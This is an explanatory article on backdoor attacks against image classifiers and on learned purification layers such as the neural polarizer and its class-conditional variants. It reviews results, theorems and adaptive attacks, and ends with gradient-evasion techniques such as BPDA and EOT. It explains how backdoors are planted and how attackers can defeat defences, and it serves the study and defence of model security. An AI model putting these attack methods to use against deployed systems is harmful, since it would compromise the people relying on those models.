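# Can learned purification layers remove backdoors when the attacker expects them?

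## Backdoors, purification and what the attacker may know

A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Training a large neural network takes a lot of computing, so many users hire a cloud service to do it or download a trained model from a public repository. This exposes them to backdoors because they are running weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that a stranger produced.

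One of many proposed ways to disable a backdoor in a trained model is to leave the network unchanged and insert a small trained module, called a purification layer, which should remove the trigger's traces from the network's internal signals and let the rest through. It is hard to tell from standard tests whether such a layer works against an attacker who expects it, and there is some reason for caution. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a history of defences in a neighbouring field that researchers tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke.

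### How a backdoor gets in

The best-known example is a stop sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, took a set of US traffic-sign photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of the stop signs, relabelled those copies as speed-limit signs and trained a network on the mixture. The yellow square is the trigger. "Speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants for triggered inputs. The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The three then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

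The backdoor doesn't require a flaw in the training procedure. Training strengthens whatever predicts the label, and in the poisoned data the yellow square predicts "speed limit" every time. The buyer's accuracy check on held-out photographs won't reveal the backdoor, because those photographs contain no yellow squares. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. This gives a defender some hope, because such neurons could be found and removed.

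Triggers come in many forms. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues needed only one bright pixel in a corner. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also lists faint images blended over the whole picture, slight geometric warps, everyday objects such as glasses, and triggers that a generator creates separately for each input. NIST observes that most existing defences were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

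Attackers also differ in how much of the process they control. Some can only add poisoned examples to a dataset that somebody else will train on. Others run the training themselves, so they know the network's exact weights and can change the training settings or edit the finished weights by hand.

### Scoring an attack and a defence

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. A defender wants to push ASR down without losing much ACC, and some papers fold the two into a Defence Effectiveness Rating:

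DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in ACC) + 1] / 2

*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tests a purification layer of the same name against a BadNets patch backdoor. The backdoor was planted by poisoning 10% of the training data in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The polarizer reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 93.79% to 1.26%, a fall of 92.53 points, and accuracy on clean images (ACC) from 91.82% to 88.93%, a fall of 2.89 points. The defence effectiveness rating is therefore (0.9253 − 0.0289 + 1) / 2 = 0.9482, or 94.82%.

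A defence that changes nothing scores 50% on this rating, not zero. In the same set of experiments, an older defence, Neural Cleanse, left one backdoor's ASR unchanged at 99.06% and received a DER of 50. The maximum score depends on how well the backdoor worked originally, so if it succeeded only 74.42% of the time, a perfect defence cannot score above 87.21%. The formula also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, which few owners of a model would do. The 2.89-point loss of accuracy in the example raises the number of mistakes on ordinary images by more than a third.

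A defence can lower ASR without restoring the correct label, because a triggered image that no longer goes to the target label may still go to another wrong one. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports "poison accuracy", the share of triggered images that return to their true class. Against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, a simple defence that shrinks and pads the image cut ASR to 0.56%, but only 36.85% of the triggered images were labelled correctly.

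### Three places to purify

A defender can intervene before the image reaches the network, inside the network while it processes the image, or in the weights themselves.

Yu and colleagues purify the input. A separate, trusted model first extracts a description of the picture ("church, tower, cloudy") and more detailed visual features. The system then blurs the picture to break up any trigger, and an image generator restores the detail, guided by the description and features. Against a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, this reduced ASR from 100% to 0.90% and ACC from 88.41% to 86.66%, and the classifier assigned 86.18% of triggered images to their true class. The main advantage of working on the input is that the defender needs no access to the classifier. Purification took about half a second per image on a data-centre graphics processor in a test with larger pictures.

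A purification layer works on the intermediate features, the numbers that a network computes on the way from image to label. Zhu and colleagues reason that a triggered image still contains its ordinary content and the trigger merely dominates the prediction, so a filter that blocks the trigger and passes the ordinary content should restore the right answer. Their filter, the polarizer, is a single linear layer trained on a small set of clean images while every original weight stays fixed.

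The third option is to change the weights. Pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs but respond to triggered ones, like the groups in the traffic-sign network, and fine-tuning continues training on clean examples. On the CIFAR-10 backdoor from the worked example, combining the two worked slightly better than the polarizer, with an ASR of 0.84% and an ACC of 91.77%, but it left ASR at 67.73% against a different backdoor attack in the same comparison. Casual retraining is even less effective. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored network on clean Swedish traffic signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones.

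Purification has no settled definition. In *Lethe* (2025), a paper on language models, it means modifying the weights, which excludes input and feature filters. *DUP* (2025), also on language models, uses the word for techniques as different as unlearning particular tokens, clipping internal activations and training a fresh model to imitate the old one. Below, a "purified model" is a backdoored model after any of these treatments.

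### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly at the time of use so that a model, even one without a backdoor, gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes untargeted examples, which can produce any wrong label, from targeted ones, which must produce a label the attacker has picked. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor is put there deliberately. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the test inputs.

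The usual way to find adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a yardstick. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still presents it as the standard benchmark attack. It goes like this:

1. Fix a perturbation bound, ρ, the largest change to the image that the attack may make. A common rule is that no pixel may move by more than a set amount.
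2. Start at a random point within that bound of the original image.
3. Compute the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) with respect to the image. For each pixel, this gives the direction of change that would increase the error.
4. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
5. If the image has gone outside the bound, pull it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
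6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss stops rising, then try again from other starting points and keep the best result.

One round is x′ = Π[x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))], where y is the true label, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to reduce the loss.

Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this and similar evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

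They also explained why defenders use PGD. Robust training combines an inner search for the perturbation that hurts the model most with an outer search for weights that keep the loss small even under that perturbation. PGD performs the inner search. Zhu and colleagues apply the same method to backdoor defense, using PGD perturbations as stand-ins for a trigger the defender has never seen. The attacker can also use PGD to modify a trigger that has stopped working.

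### Who moves when, and knowing what

Mingli Zhu and Baoyuan Wu, who helped develop the neural polarizer, later worked on attacks. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) describes the contest between attacker and defender in four stages. First, the attacker poisons the data, controls the training, or does both. The defender then receives the model and, in the third stage, purifies it using some clean examples. Finally, the model is put to use and the attacker submits inputs. The attacker can no longer change the model by then, but can still choose the trigger, which need not be the original one.

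The attacker acts both before the defence, by planting the backdoor, and after it, by presenting the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu point out that most backdoor research concentrates on the planting and then uses the same trigger at the end, as if no defence had been applied in between.

How dangerous those two moves are depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner defined three levels of knowledge for attacks on defences that try to detect adversarial examples, and the levels apply well here too. An attacker with zero knowledge does not know that a defence exists. One with limited knowledge knows what kind of defence it is and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained parameters. One with perfect knowledge also has the parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge can still train a substitute defence in the same way on other data, attack that, and see whether the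 attack also works on the real defence.

How much the attacker knows can completely determine whether a defense works. One handwritten-digit detector that Carlini and Wagner rebuilt flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an unaware attacker. It stopped none from an attacker with perfect knowledge, who had to change the images only about 10% more on average.

NIST sorts attacks a little differently, into white-box (full knowledge of the system), black-box (little beyond the ability to send queries) and grey-box (anything in between). It classes adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, as white-box. For backdoors, it helps to separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the defence. An attacker who trained the network knows every weight but may not know that the buyer will add a filter. If the attacker does learn of a filter like the polarizer, which leaves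 the original weights unchanged, the only parameters they still don't know are those of one small layer.

The attacker also cannot know a purification layer's trained parameters while planting the backdoor, because the defender has not trained the layer yet.

| What the attacker knows | While planting the backdoor | After purification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | Plants an ordinary backdoor | Submits the original trigger |
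| The method | Can rehearse the defence on a private copy and train the backdoor to withstand it | Can build substitute purified models and adjust the trigger on those |
| The method and the trained parameters | Not yet possible | Can run PGD directly on the purified model |

An attacker who can query the purified model and see its scores can also adjust the trigger by trial and error.

The ASR of 1.26% in the worked example belongs in the top row because Zhu and colleagues ran the BadNets attack in its default configuration and tested with the trigger it had planted. Here, a purification layer survives only if ASR stays low against the strongest attacker in the table, who prepares the backdoor with the method in mind and then adjusts the trigger using access to the trained layer, and if ACC falls by no more than the model's owner can accept. How low ASR must be depends partly on the attack,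 since PGD with a large perturbation bound will push inputs to a chosen label even in a model that never had a backdoor.

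## How a learned purification layer is built and trained

The neural polarizer, the layer from the worked example, is a single linear transformation that a defender can train in about a minute. The difficulty is that the defender must train it to block a trigger without knowing what the trigger looks like or which label it leads to. In 2023, its designers did this using projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbations. They later found a weakness in how they guessed the label and released a revised version in 2025.

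### One linear layer in a frozen network

A typical image classifier passes a picture through a series of convolutional layers. Each layer outputs a stack of C channels, and each channel is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the picture. Zhu and colleagues insert the polarizer, a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation, between two of these layers.

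At each grid position, the 1×1 convolution computes C new channel values as weighted sums of the C old ones, using the same C × C weights everywhere. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts each channel. After training, the two operations together multiply the channel values at each position by a fixed matrix and add a constant. If a trigger produces a characteristic combination of channel values, this matrix can cancel that combination and let others through. But the layer can't treat the same combination differently depending on what surrounds it, because it processes each position separately.

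The layer is designed so that its output has the same shape as its input and the next layer can use it. Training has to ensure that clean and triggered images both receive their true labels, instead of triggered images receiving the target label.

### Three losses

Zhu and colleagues begin with an imaginary defender who knows the trigger and the target label T. Let x be a clean image with true label y, x_Δ the same image with the trigger added, and s_k the probability that the purified network gives to class k. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

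- The clean loss, −log s_y(x), is the standard cross-entropy. It is small when the network classifies clean images correctly.
- The target loss, −log(1 − s_T(x_Δ)), rises steeply as the probability of the target label on a triggered image approaches 1.
- The recovery loss, −log s_y(x_Δ) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} s_k(x_Δ)), has one term that pulls the triggered image towards its true label and another that pushes down the most probable wrong label.

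Suppose the purified network gives a triggered stop sign a 70% probability of being a speed-limit sign, the attacker's target, and a 20% probability of being a stop sign. The target loss is −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20 and the recovery loss is −log 0.2 − log 0.3 ≈ 2.81. If training shifts those probabilities to 5% and 90%, the losses fall to about 0.05 and 0.16. The target loss equals the second term of the recovery loss here because the target label is the most probable wrong label. It would differ from that term if another wrong label were more probable. In the main experiments, the clean loss has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0.4 each.

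The recovery loss is meant to restore the true labels of triggered images, but Zhu and colleagues report only ACC, ASR and DER, which don't measure how often it does.

### Stand-ins for the trigger and the target

A real defender has only the backdoored network and some clean images. For the target label, Zhu and colleagues substitute the runner-up class, meaning the wrong class with the highest score on the clean image:

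y′ = argmax_{k≠y} f̂_k(x; θ)

Here f̂ is the purified network and θ denotes the polarizer's weights. Each image gets its own runner-up, which can change during training. Because the defender guesses the target separately for each image, they don't have to assume that the attacker chose only one.

For the trigger, they substitute a targeted PGD perturbation, the change to the image that best pushes it towards the runner-up class without exceeding the perturbation bound ρ:

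δ* = argmin_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} CE(f̂(x + δ; θ), y′)

CE is the cross-entropy. The bound limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), not the change to each pixel. The bound is 3 for CIFAR-10's small images and 6 for larger ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 0.05.

A targeted perturbation may resemble the trigger because a backdoor gives the network an easy route to the target label, and a search for easy routes to that label may well find it. Zhu and colleagues measured the resemblance directly for one backdoor, whose trigger is a faint picture blended over the image. In the backdoored network's internal features, the distance from the triggered image was 36.4 for an image with a targeted perturbation and 93.84 for one with an untargeted perturbation. The targeted version is closer,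 although 36.4 is not obviously close.

The training is a two-level optimisation, the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues described, confined to one layer (step 4 is the inner search and step 5 the outer one):

1. Set the polarizer to the identity, so that at first it changes nothing, and freeze the rest of the network.
2. Train the polarizer on the clean loss alone for five epochs (passes through the clean images).
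3. Take a batch of 128 clean images and find the runner-up class for each.
4. Run targeted PGD towards those classes, against the purified network as it currently stands.
5. Compute the three losses, with the perturbed images in place of triggered ones, and take one gradient step on the polarizer's weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 50 epochs.

Training with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images took 55 seconds, compared with 1,169 seconds for fine-pruning, which combines pruning and fine-tuning. The procedure uses no real triggers, so the layer will block the attacker's trigger only if what it learned from the perturbations also applies to that trigger.

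### Results against eight standard attacks

Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of 64×64-pixel images) and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data and the defender had clean images amounting to 5% of it. These are the CIFAR-10 results on PreAct-ResNet18, a common medium-sized network:

| Attack | Trigger | ACC before → after (%) | ASR before → after (%) |
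|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | White 3×3 square | 91.82 → 88.93 | 93.79 → 1.26 |
| BadNets, every class a target | White 3×3 square | 91.89 → 91.41 | 74.42 → 0.89 |
| Blended | Cartoon picture at 20% strength | 93.69 → 91.18 | 99.76 → 0.41 |
| Input-Aware | Separate pattern generated for each image | 94.03 → 89.57 | 98.35 → 0.11 |
| LF | Smooth, low-frequency perturbation | 93.01 → 90.06 | 99.06 → 0.21 |
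| SSBA | Faint pattern encoded into each image | 92.88 → 90.88 | 97.07 → 2.77 |
| Trojan | Pattern optimised in advance | 93.47 → 92.37 | 99.99 → 6.51 |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 92.80 → 91.57 | 98.90 → 0.80 |

The average ASR after the defence was 1.62%. Six older defences in the same comparison averaged between 6.11% and 57.38%, mostly because each failed badly against one or more attacks. The polarizer lowered accuracy by about two points. Fine-pruning kept a higher average ACC, 92.51% against 90.75%, but left an average ASR of 15.49%.

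On the traffic signs, the polarizer reduced the average ASR from 97.71% to 3.76% and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Accuracy fell much more on Tiny ImageNet, from 56.47% to 50.54%, while ASR fell from 89.90% to 2.17%. Some individual results were weaker than these averages, including an ASR of 9.33% for the every-class version of BadNets on traffic signs and 9.99% for the blended trigger on a different network design, VGG19-BN.

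The Trojan attack had the highest remaining ASR in the CIFAR-10 table, at 6.51%. Zhu and colleagues also trained two variants of the polarizer for a defender who knows the real target label, and these cut the Trojan ASR to 0.00% and 0.04%. This suggests that the ASR stayed higher because the runner-up class was a poor guess at the target label.

The polarizer did worse against the blended trigger at every poisoning rate tested other than the 10% used in the main comparison. ASR was 0.41% at that rate, but 11.06% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data, 4.41% at 20%, 3.78% at 30% and 24.92% at 40%. Zhu and colleagues describe the defence as notably stable across poisoning rates, but this is fair only for the other three attacks in that experiment, where ASR never exceeded 3.88%.

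With only 50 clean images, five per class, the layer still reduced ASR to 0.20% for BadNets, 8.97% for SSBA and 10.83% for LF, with accuracies between 86.91% and 89.48%.

### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each loss contributes, Zhu and colleagues trained the polarizer with some of the losses removed. The clean loss was always present. The figures are ASRs on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

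| Losses added to the clean loss | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 99.63 | 95.90 |
| Target loss | 0.27 | 98.32 | 0.80 |
| Recovery loss, true-label term only | 1.19 | 2.01 | 9.60 |
| Recovery loss, wrong-label term only | 0.38 | 18.28 | 1.06 |
| Recovery loss, both terms | 0.21 | 1.73 | 7.63 |
| Target loss and recovery loss | 1.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The worked example's success against BadNets is no evidence that PGD perturbations are good stand-ins for triggers, because almost anything removes that backdoor. In the BadNets column, training the inserted layer on clean images alone, without perturbations, cut ASR to 1.18%, slightly better than the full method, and left accuracy 2.5 points higher. The other two columns are much better evidence, because those backdoors survived almost intact when the layer was trained without perturbations.

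The kind of perturbation matters too. Untargeted PGD left ASR at 17.24% for LF, 14.22% for SSBA and 11.43% for Trojan, though accuracy was higher than with the targeted version, by about 1.5 percentage points for LF. A single untargeted perturbation shared by many images did far worse, leaving ASR at 75.42% for LF and 52.36% for SSBA, and it also reduced accuracy more.

So does the place where the defender inserts the layer. Zhu and colleagues tried five depths in three other networks (VGG19, Inception-V3 and DenseNet161) against four attacks and averaged the results:

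| Position of the polarizer | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No polarizer | 87.95 | 94.99 |
| Shallow | 53.74 | 32.51 |
| Middle | 85.94 | 40.61 |
| Third-to-last layer | 86.76 | 7.81 |
| Second-to-last layer | 86.31 | 5.95 |
| Last layer | 86.73 | 3.19 |

In Inception-V3, a polarizer placed in an early layer reduced accuracy to between 10% and 19%, about the level of guessing. The proposed explanation is that a small disturbance early in a network grows on its way to the output, while the trigger and the content become easier to separate in later layers.

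A more elaborate filter did not help. Stacking two of the convolution-and-normalisation blocks reduced the network's accuracy to about 10% under four of seven attacks, possibly because 2,500 images were too few to train them. Zhu and colleagues also tried two denoising layers from work on adversarial examples, which left average ASRs of 66.65% and 67.14%. Both layers have a residual connection, which adds the unfiltered input back to the output and may let the trigger's features bypass the filter.

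### A filter for each class

In *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how the guess about the target label affects the defense. They took a CIFAR-10 network with a Trojan backdoor and trained the polarizer as before, changing only the label the perturbations aimed at. When that label was the attacker's real target, ASR fell steadily and accuracy barely dropped. When it was a different label, the backdoor survived. With random labels or untargeted perturbations, ASR fluctuated during training.

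The losses help explain this. A perturbation towards "cat" creates features that lead to "cat", and training adjusts the layer to cancel those features. If the trigger leads to "aeroplane" through different features, training need not affect them. The runner-up rule picks the attacker's target only on images where that class comes second. It still often works. The 2023 polarizer reduced the Trojan attack's ASR to 0.51% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.00% on traffic signs.

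The class-conditional neural polarizer (CNPD) avoids the guess by exploiting the attack itself. During training it treats every class as a possible target. When somebody submits an image, it goes through these steps:

1. The backdoored network classifies the image without any filter. Call the predicted class c.
2. The filter for class c processes the image's internal features.
3. The remaining layers of the network turn the filtered features into the final label.

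If the image carries a working trigger, c is the attacker's target, so the system selects the filter trained against that target. On an ordinary image, c is usually the true class, so the filter for "cat" must pass real cats while blocking images manipulated to be classified as "cat". This adds little computation at inference, because only the layers after the insertion point run twice. The method assumes that the attacker's target can be identified from the unfiltered network's output, which an attacker might try to prevent.

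Zhu and colleagues built three variants:

- *Replicated* (r-CNPD) has a separate polarizer for every class, each with the original design.
- *Embedding-based* (e-CNPD) has one shared filter. It adds a learned grid of numbers for the predicted class as an extra channel, then applies two convolution-and-normalisation blocks with a nonlinear step between them.
- *Attention-based* (a-CNPD) also shares one module. It uses a learned description of the predicted class to compute how strongly to mix the channels, and then applies a final convolution-and-normalisation block. The mixing weights depend only on the class, so for any given class this is again a linear filter.

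The figures below are for CIFAR-10, except the training times, which are for Tiny ImageNet. The averages cover the seven single-target attacks in the earlier table.

| | 2023 polarizer | r-CNPD | e-CNPD | a-CNPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ACC (%) | 90.65 | 91.78 | 91.67 | 91.84 |
| Average ASR (%) | 1.72 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 0.46 |
| ASR, Trojan (%) | 6.51 | 0.01 | 1.92 | 0.01 |
| ASR, WaNet (%) | 0.80 | 3.29 | 2.47 | 1.08 |
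| Training time (minutes) | 7.17 | 503.87 | 7.48 | 8.50 |

The new filters fixed the problem with the Trojan attack and recovered about a point of accuracy, but the WaNet attack was slightly more successful against all three new filters than against the original. The replicated version becomes impractical when there are many classes, since 200 classes require 200 polarizers. Zhu and colleagues don't report its attack success rate on Tiny ImageNet.

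The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right class, because the class-conditional filters sit before the last convolutional layer and the 2023 polarizer sits before the second-to-last. The earlier experiment with other networks showed that a deeper position helps by itself. The two 2023 variants that were given the target label are better evidence of the effect of class choice, since they removed the Trojan backdoor with the old design.

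a-CNPD is still weak when clean data is scarce. When Zhu and colleagues cut the clean images to 250, or 0.5% of the training set, the attack success rate was still 20.70% for Trojan and 9.64% for the blended trigger. With 50 images, the Trojan rate was only 2.02%, so the results with so few images look erratic.

They also used the polarizer as a detector, which flags an image as triggered if the network labels it differently with and without the polarizer. On CIFAR-10 this caught an average of 99.68% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 5.52% of clean ones, better on both counts than the four existing detectors they compared it with. For an owner who can reject suspicious images, a flag may be more useful than a corrected label.

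### The two theorems

The 2025 paper includes two theorems in support of the class-conditional filters. Theorem 1 concerns whether a suitable filter exists. Its setting is a kernel classifier, a model that first maps each input x to a feature vector φ(x) in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions and then applies a linear function to it. The assumptions are:

- The backdoored classifier h_bd minimises the expected squared error over the poisoned dataset.
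- Different inputs have different feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues explain this as requiring that the trigger doesn't completely overwrite the features of the original image.

Let M(X) be 1 if input X is poisoned and 0 if not. The theorem states that for each class y there is a non-trivial linear projection P_y of the features such that

Cov(⟨P_y φ(X), h_bd⟩, M(X) | Y = y) = 0.

After the projection filters the features, the classifier's output within class y no longer correlates with the presence of the trigger. The 2023 paper has a similar lemma for a two-class problem, but it does not treat the classes separately. The lemma also assumes that the attacker poisoned some but not all of the data.

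Zero covariance with a yes-or-no variable means only that triggered and clean inputs get the same output on average, so individual triggered inputs can still get wrong outputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the filtered features remain good enough to classify anything, or that training on perturbations finds the projection. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a deep network with many classes usually falls outside the kernel setting, and it presents its lemma only as insight.

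Theorem 2 concerns what the training minimises. Let D be a set of images from classes other than the target. The backdoor risk R_bd(h) of a classifier h is the share of images in D that h assigns to T once they carry the trigger, which is the ASR. The CNPD risk R_cnpd(h) is the share for which some perturbation no longer than ρ makes h output the wrong label that the backdoored model gives to the triggered image. The assumptions are:

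- The backdoor always works, so h_bd(x_Δ) = T for every x in D.
- The trigger lies within the perturbation bound, so ‖x_Δ − x‖ ≤ ρ for those images.

Then R_bd(h) ≤ R_cnpd(h). Because the backdoor always works, the label in the definition of the CNPD risk is T for every image. The trigger is a change no longer than ρ, so it is one of the perturbations the definition covers, and the worst perturbation must succeed at least as often as the trigger does.

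This proof does not depend on how the defender built h, so the inequality also holds for the unpurified network, where both risks are 100%. The inequality is informative when the CNPD risk is low. The defender cannot easily know whether it is, because the definition covers every perturbation up to ρ, while training tries only those that five steps of PGD find.

The second assumption also excludes some of the triggers used in the experiments. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the white BadNets square is a change of length 2.6 on a mid-grey corner, which is within the CIFAR-10 bound of 3, but 5.2 on a black one. The blended trigger moves every pixel a fifth of the way towards another picture. This change is longer than 3 if the two pictures typically differ by more than about 0.27 per value, as unrelated pictures usually do. CNPD stopped both triggers in practice, so it can work where the theorem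 doesn't apply, but an attacker can avoid the guarantee by choosing a trigger longer than ρ.

### Attacks designed with the layer in mind

The eight attacks in the 2023 table and the ten in the 2025 preprint all used the default settings of BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. The preprint added FTrojan, which hides its trigger in an image's frequencies, and Adap-Blend. Adap-Blend is an adaptive attack, but it was designed against a different family of defences, which separate poisoned from clean examples by their internal features. On traffic signs, e-CNPD and a-CNPD cut Adap-Blend's ASR from 79.31% to 0.00%, and r-CNPD cut it to 4.52%. Neither the main text nor the appendix of the preprint includes an attack designed against the class-conditional filters.

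For the original polarizer there is one such test. It is missing from the June 2023 preprint by Zhu and colleagues but appears in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The attacker knows the defence strategy and responds by applying adversarial training to the backdoored network before releasing it. Zhu and colleagues don't spell out why this should help, but a network that already resists small perturbations might lead the defender's PGD to find stand-ins that look less like the trigger. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

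| Attack | ACC before defence, ordinary → adversarially trained (%) | ASR after polarizer, ordinary → adversarially trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 93.69 → 86.00 | 0.41 → 3.92 |
| Input-Aware | 94.03 → 84.98 | 0.11 → 4.47 |
| LF | 93.01 → 84.15 | 0.21 → 4.89 |
| SSBA | 92.88 → 84.34 | 2.77 → 5.22 |

The polarizer held up fairly well. On the same four networks, i-BAU, an older defence that retrains the whole network on adversarial perturbations, left ASRs between 24.54% and 94.30%. Zhu and colleagues call the increase in ASR slight, citing SSBA, which had the smallest increase of the four. For LF, the ASR rose more than twentyfold, though from a very low base. The attacker's preparation also lowered clean accuracy by seven to nine points, which might make a buyer who knows how such networks normally perform suspicious.

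Adversarial training is a fairly general response to the polarizer. The attacker in this test did not test the attack on a private copy of the layer or train the backdoor to survive one, and used the planted trigger unchanged after the polarizer was added. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 paper includes an attacker who runs PGD on the finished purified model.

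## Obfuscated gradients and the attacks that get around them

If an attacker runs PGD on a purified model and finds nothing, either no change within the perturbation bound fools the model, or such a change exists and the search missed it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that researchers had often mistaken the second case for the first. Of nine defences from one conference, seven owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients, which means their design denied the attacker a useful gradient but inputs that fooled the model still existed.

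Gradient masking, the broader term, covers any model whose gradients don't help find adversarial examples. Some models acquire misleading gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated" for masking that results from the defence's design, whether or not the designer intended it.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Shattered gradients occur when part of the defence has no derivative, when numerical errors corrupt the derivative, or when following it doesn't raise the loss. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero and PGD doesn't move. But a somewhat larger change does change the rounded value, and the classifier behind the rounding is as easy to fool as before.

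Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, such as resizing each image by a random amount. PGD computes a gradient for one random draw, but the defence makes a new draw when it classifies the finished image. A step that helps the attack under one draw may hurt it under the next, even if some other change to the image would fool the model under nearly all draws.

Exploding and vanishing gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a loop. To differentiate through the loop, the attacker has to unroll it into one very deep network and multiply the derivatives of every pass. If each pass contributes a factor of 0.9, the product over 200 passes is about 0.0000000007. If each contributes 1.1, it is about 190 million. At such extremes, numerical errors can hide the gradient direction that PGD uses, even though the classifier may be no harder to fool.

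### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Write the defended model as f(g(x)), where g is the purifier and f the classifier. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ ∇f(u), with u = g(x).

J_g(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's outputs with respect to its inputs. The obfuscation is all in this matrix, while ∇f(u) is the classifier's ordinary gradient. A purifier is supposed to return something close to the image it received, so g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of the function that returns its input unchanged is the identity matrix, so the attacker puts the identity in place of J_g(x):

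∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), with u = g(x).

Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forwards through the real purifier and the classifier, computes the gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified image. If the defence contains a layer whose output doesn't resemble its input, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that approximates the layer.

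Suppose an image has one pixel, and the defence rounds it to the nearest tenth. The classifier gives a wrong label a score of u², where u is the rounded value, and chooses that label when the score exceeds 0.2. The pixel starts at 0.42 and the perturbation bound is 0.05, so the attacker can use any value from 0.37 to 0.47. The attack's step size is 0.02.

| Steps taken | Pixel | Rounded pixel | Score for wrong label | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
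|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |

The true gradient is zero, so PGD stays at 0.42 however long it runs. The BPDA gradient is the derivative of u² at the rounded value, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is positive, so the attacker increases the pixel. The first step has no visible effect. After the second, the pixel rounds to 0.5 and the classifier chooses the wrong label. (PGD usually starts at a random point, and in this example one start in five would land at 0.45 or above by luck. In a real picture, thousands of pixels would have to land well at once.)

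The forward pass must use the real purifier. If the attacker left out the rounding, the score would exceed 0.2 at a pixel value of 0.448, and the attack might stop there. But the real defence rounds 0.448 down to 0.4 and gives the correct label. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was useless against one of the nine defences and many times less effective against another.

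BPDA follows slightly wrong gradients, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, warn that attacks often do worse with BPDA than without it unless the attacker applies it very carefully. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

### Expectation over transformation

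Against a randomised defence, the attacker wants an image that fools the classifier on average over the random draws. Let t be a transformation that the defence draws from a distribution T. For sufficiently smooth functions, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

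The attacker draws k transformations, computes a gradient for each and steps along the mean. This is expectation over transformation (EOT).

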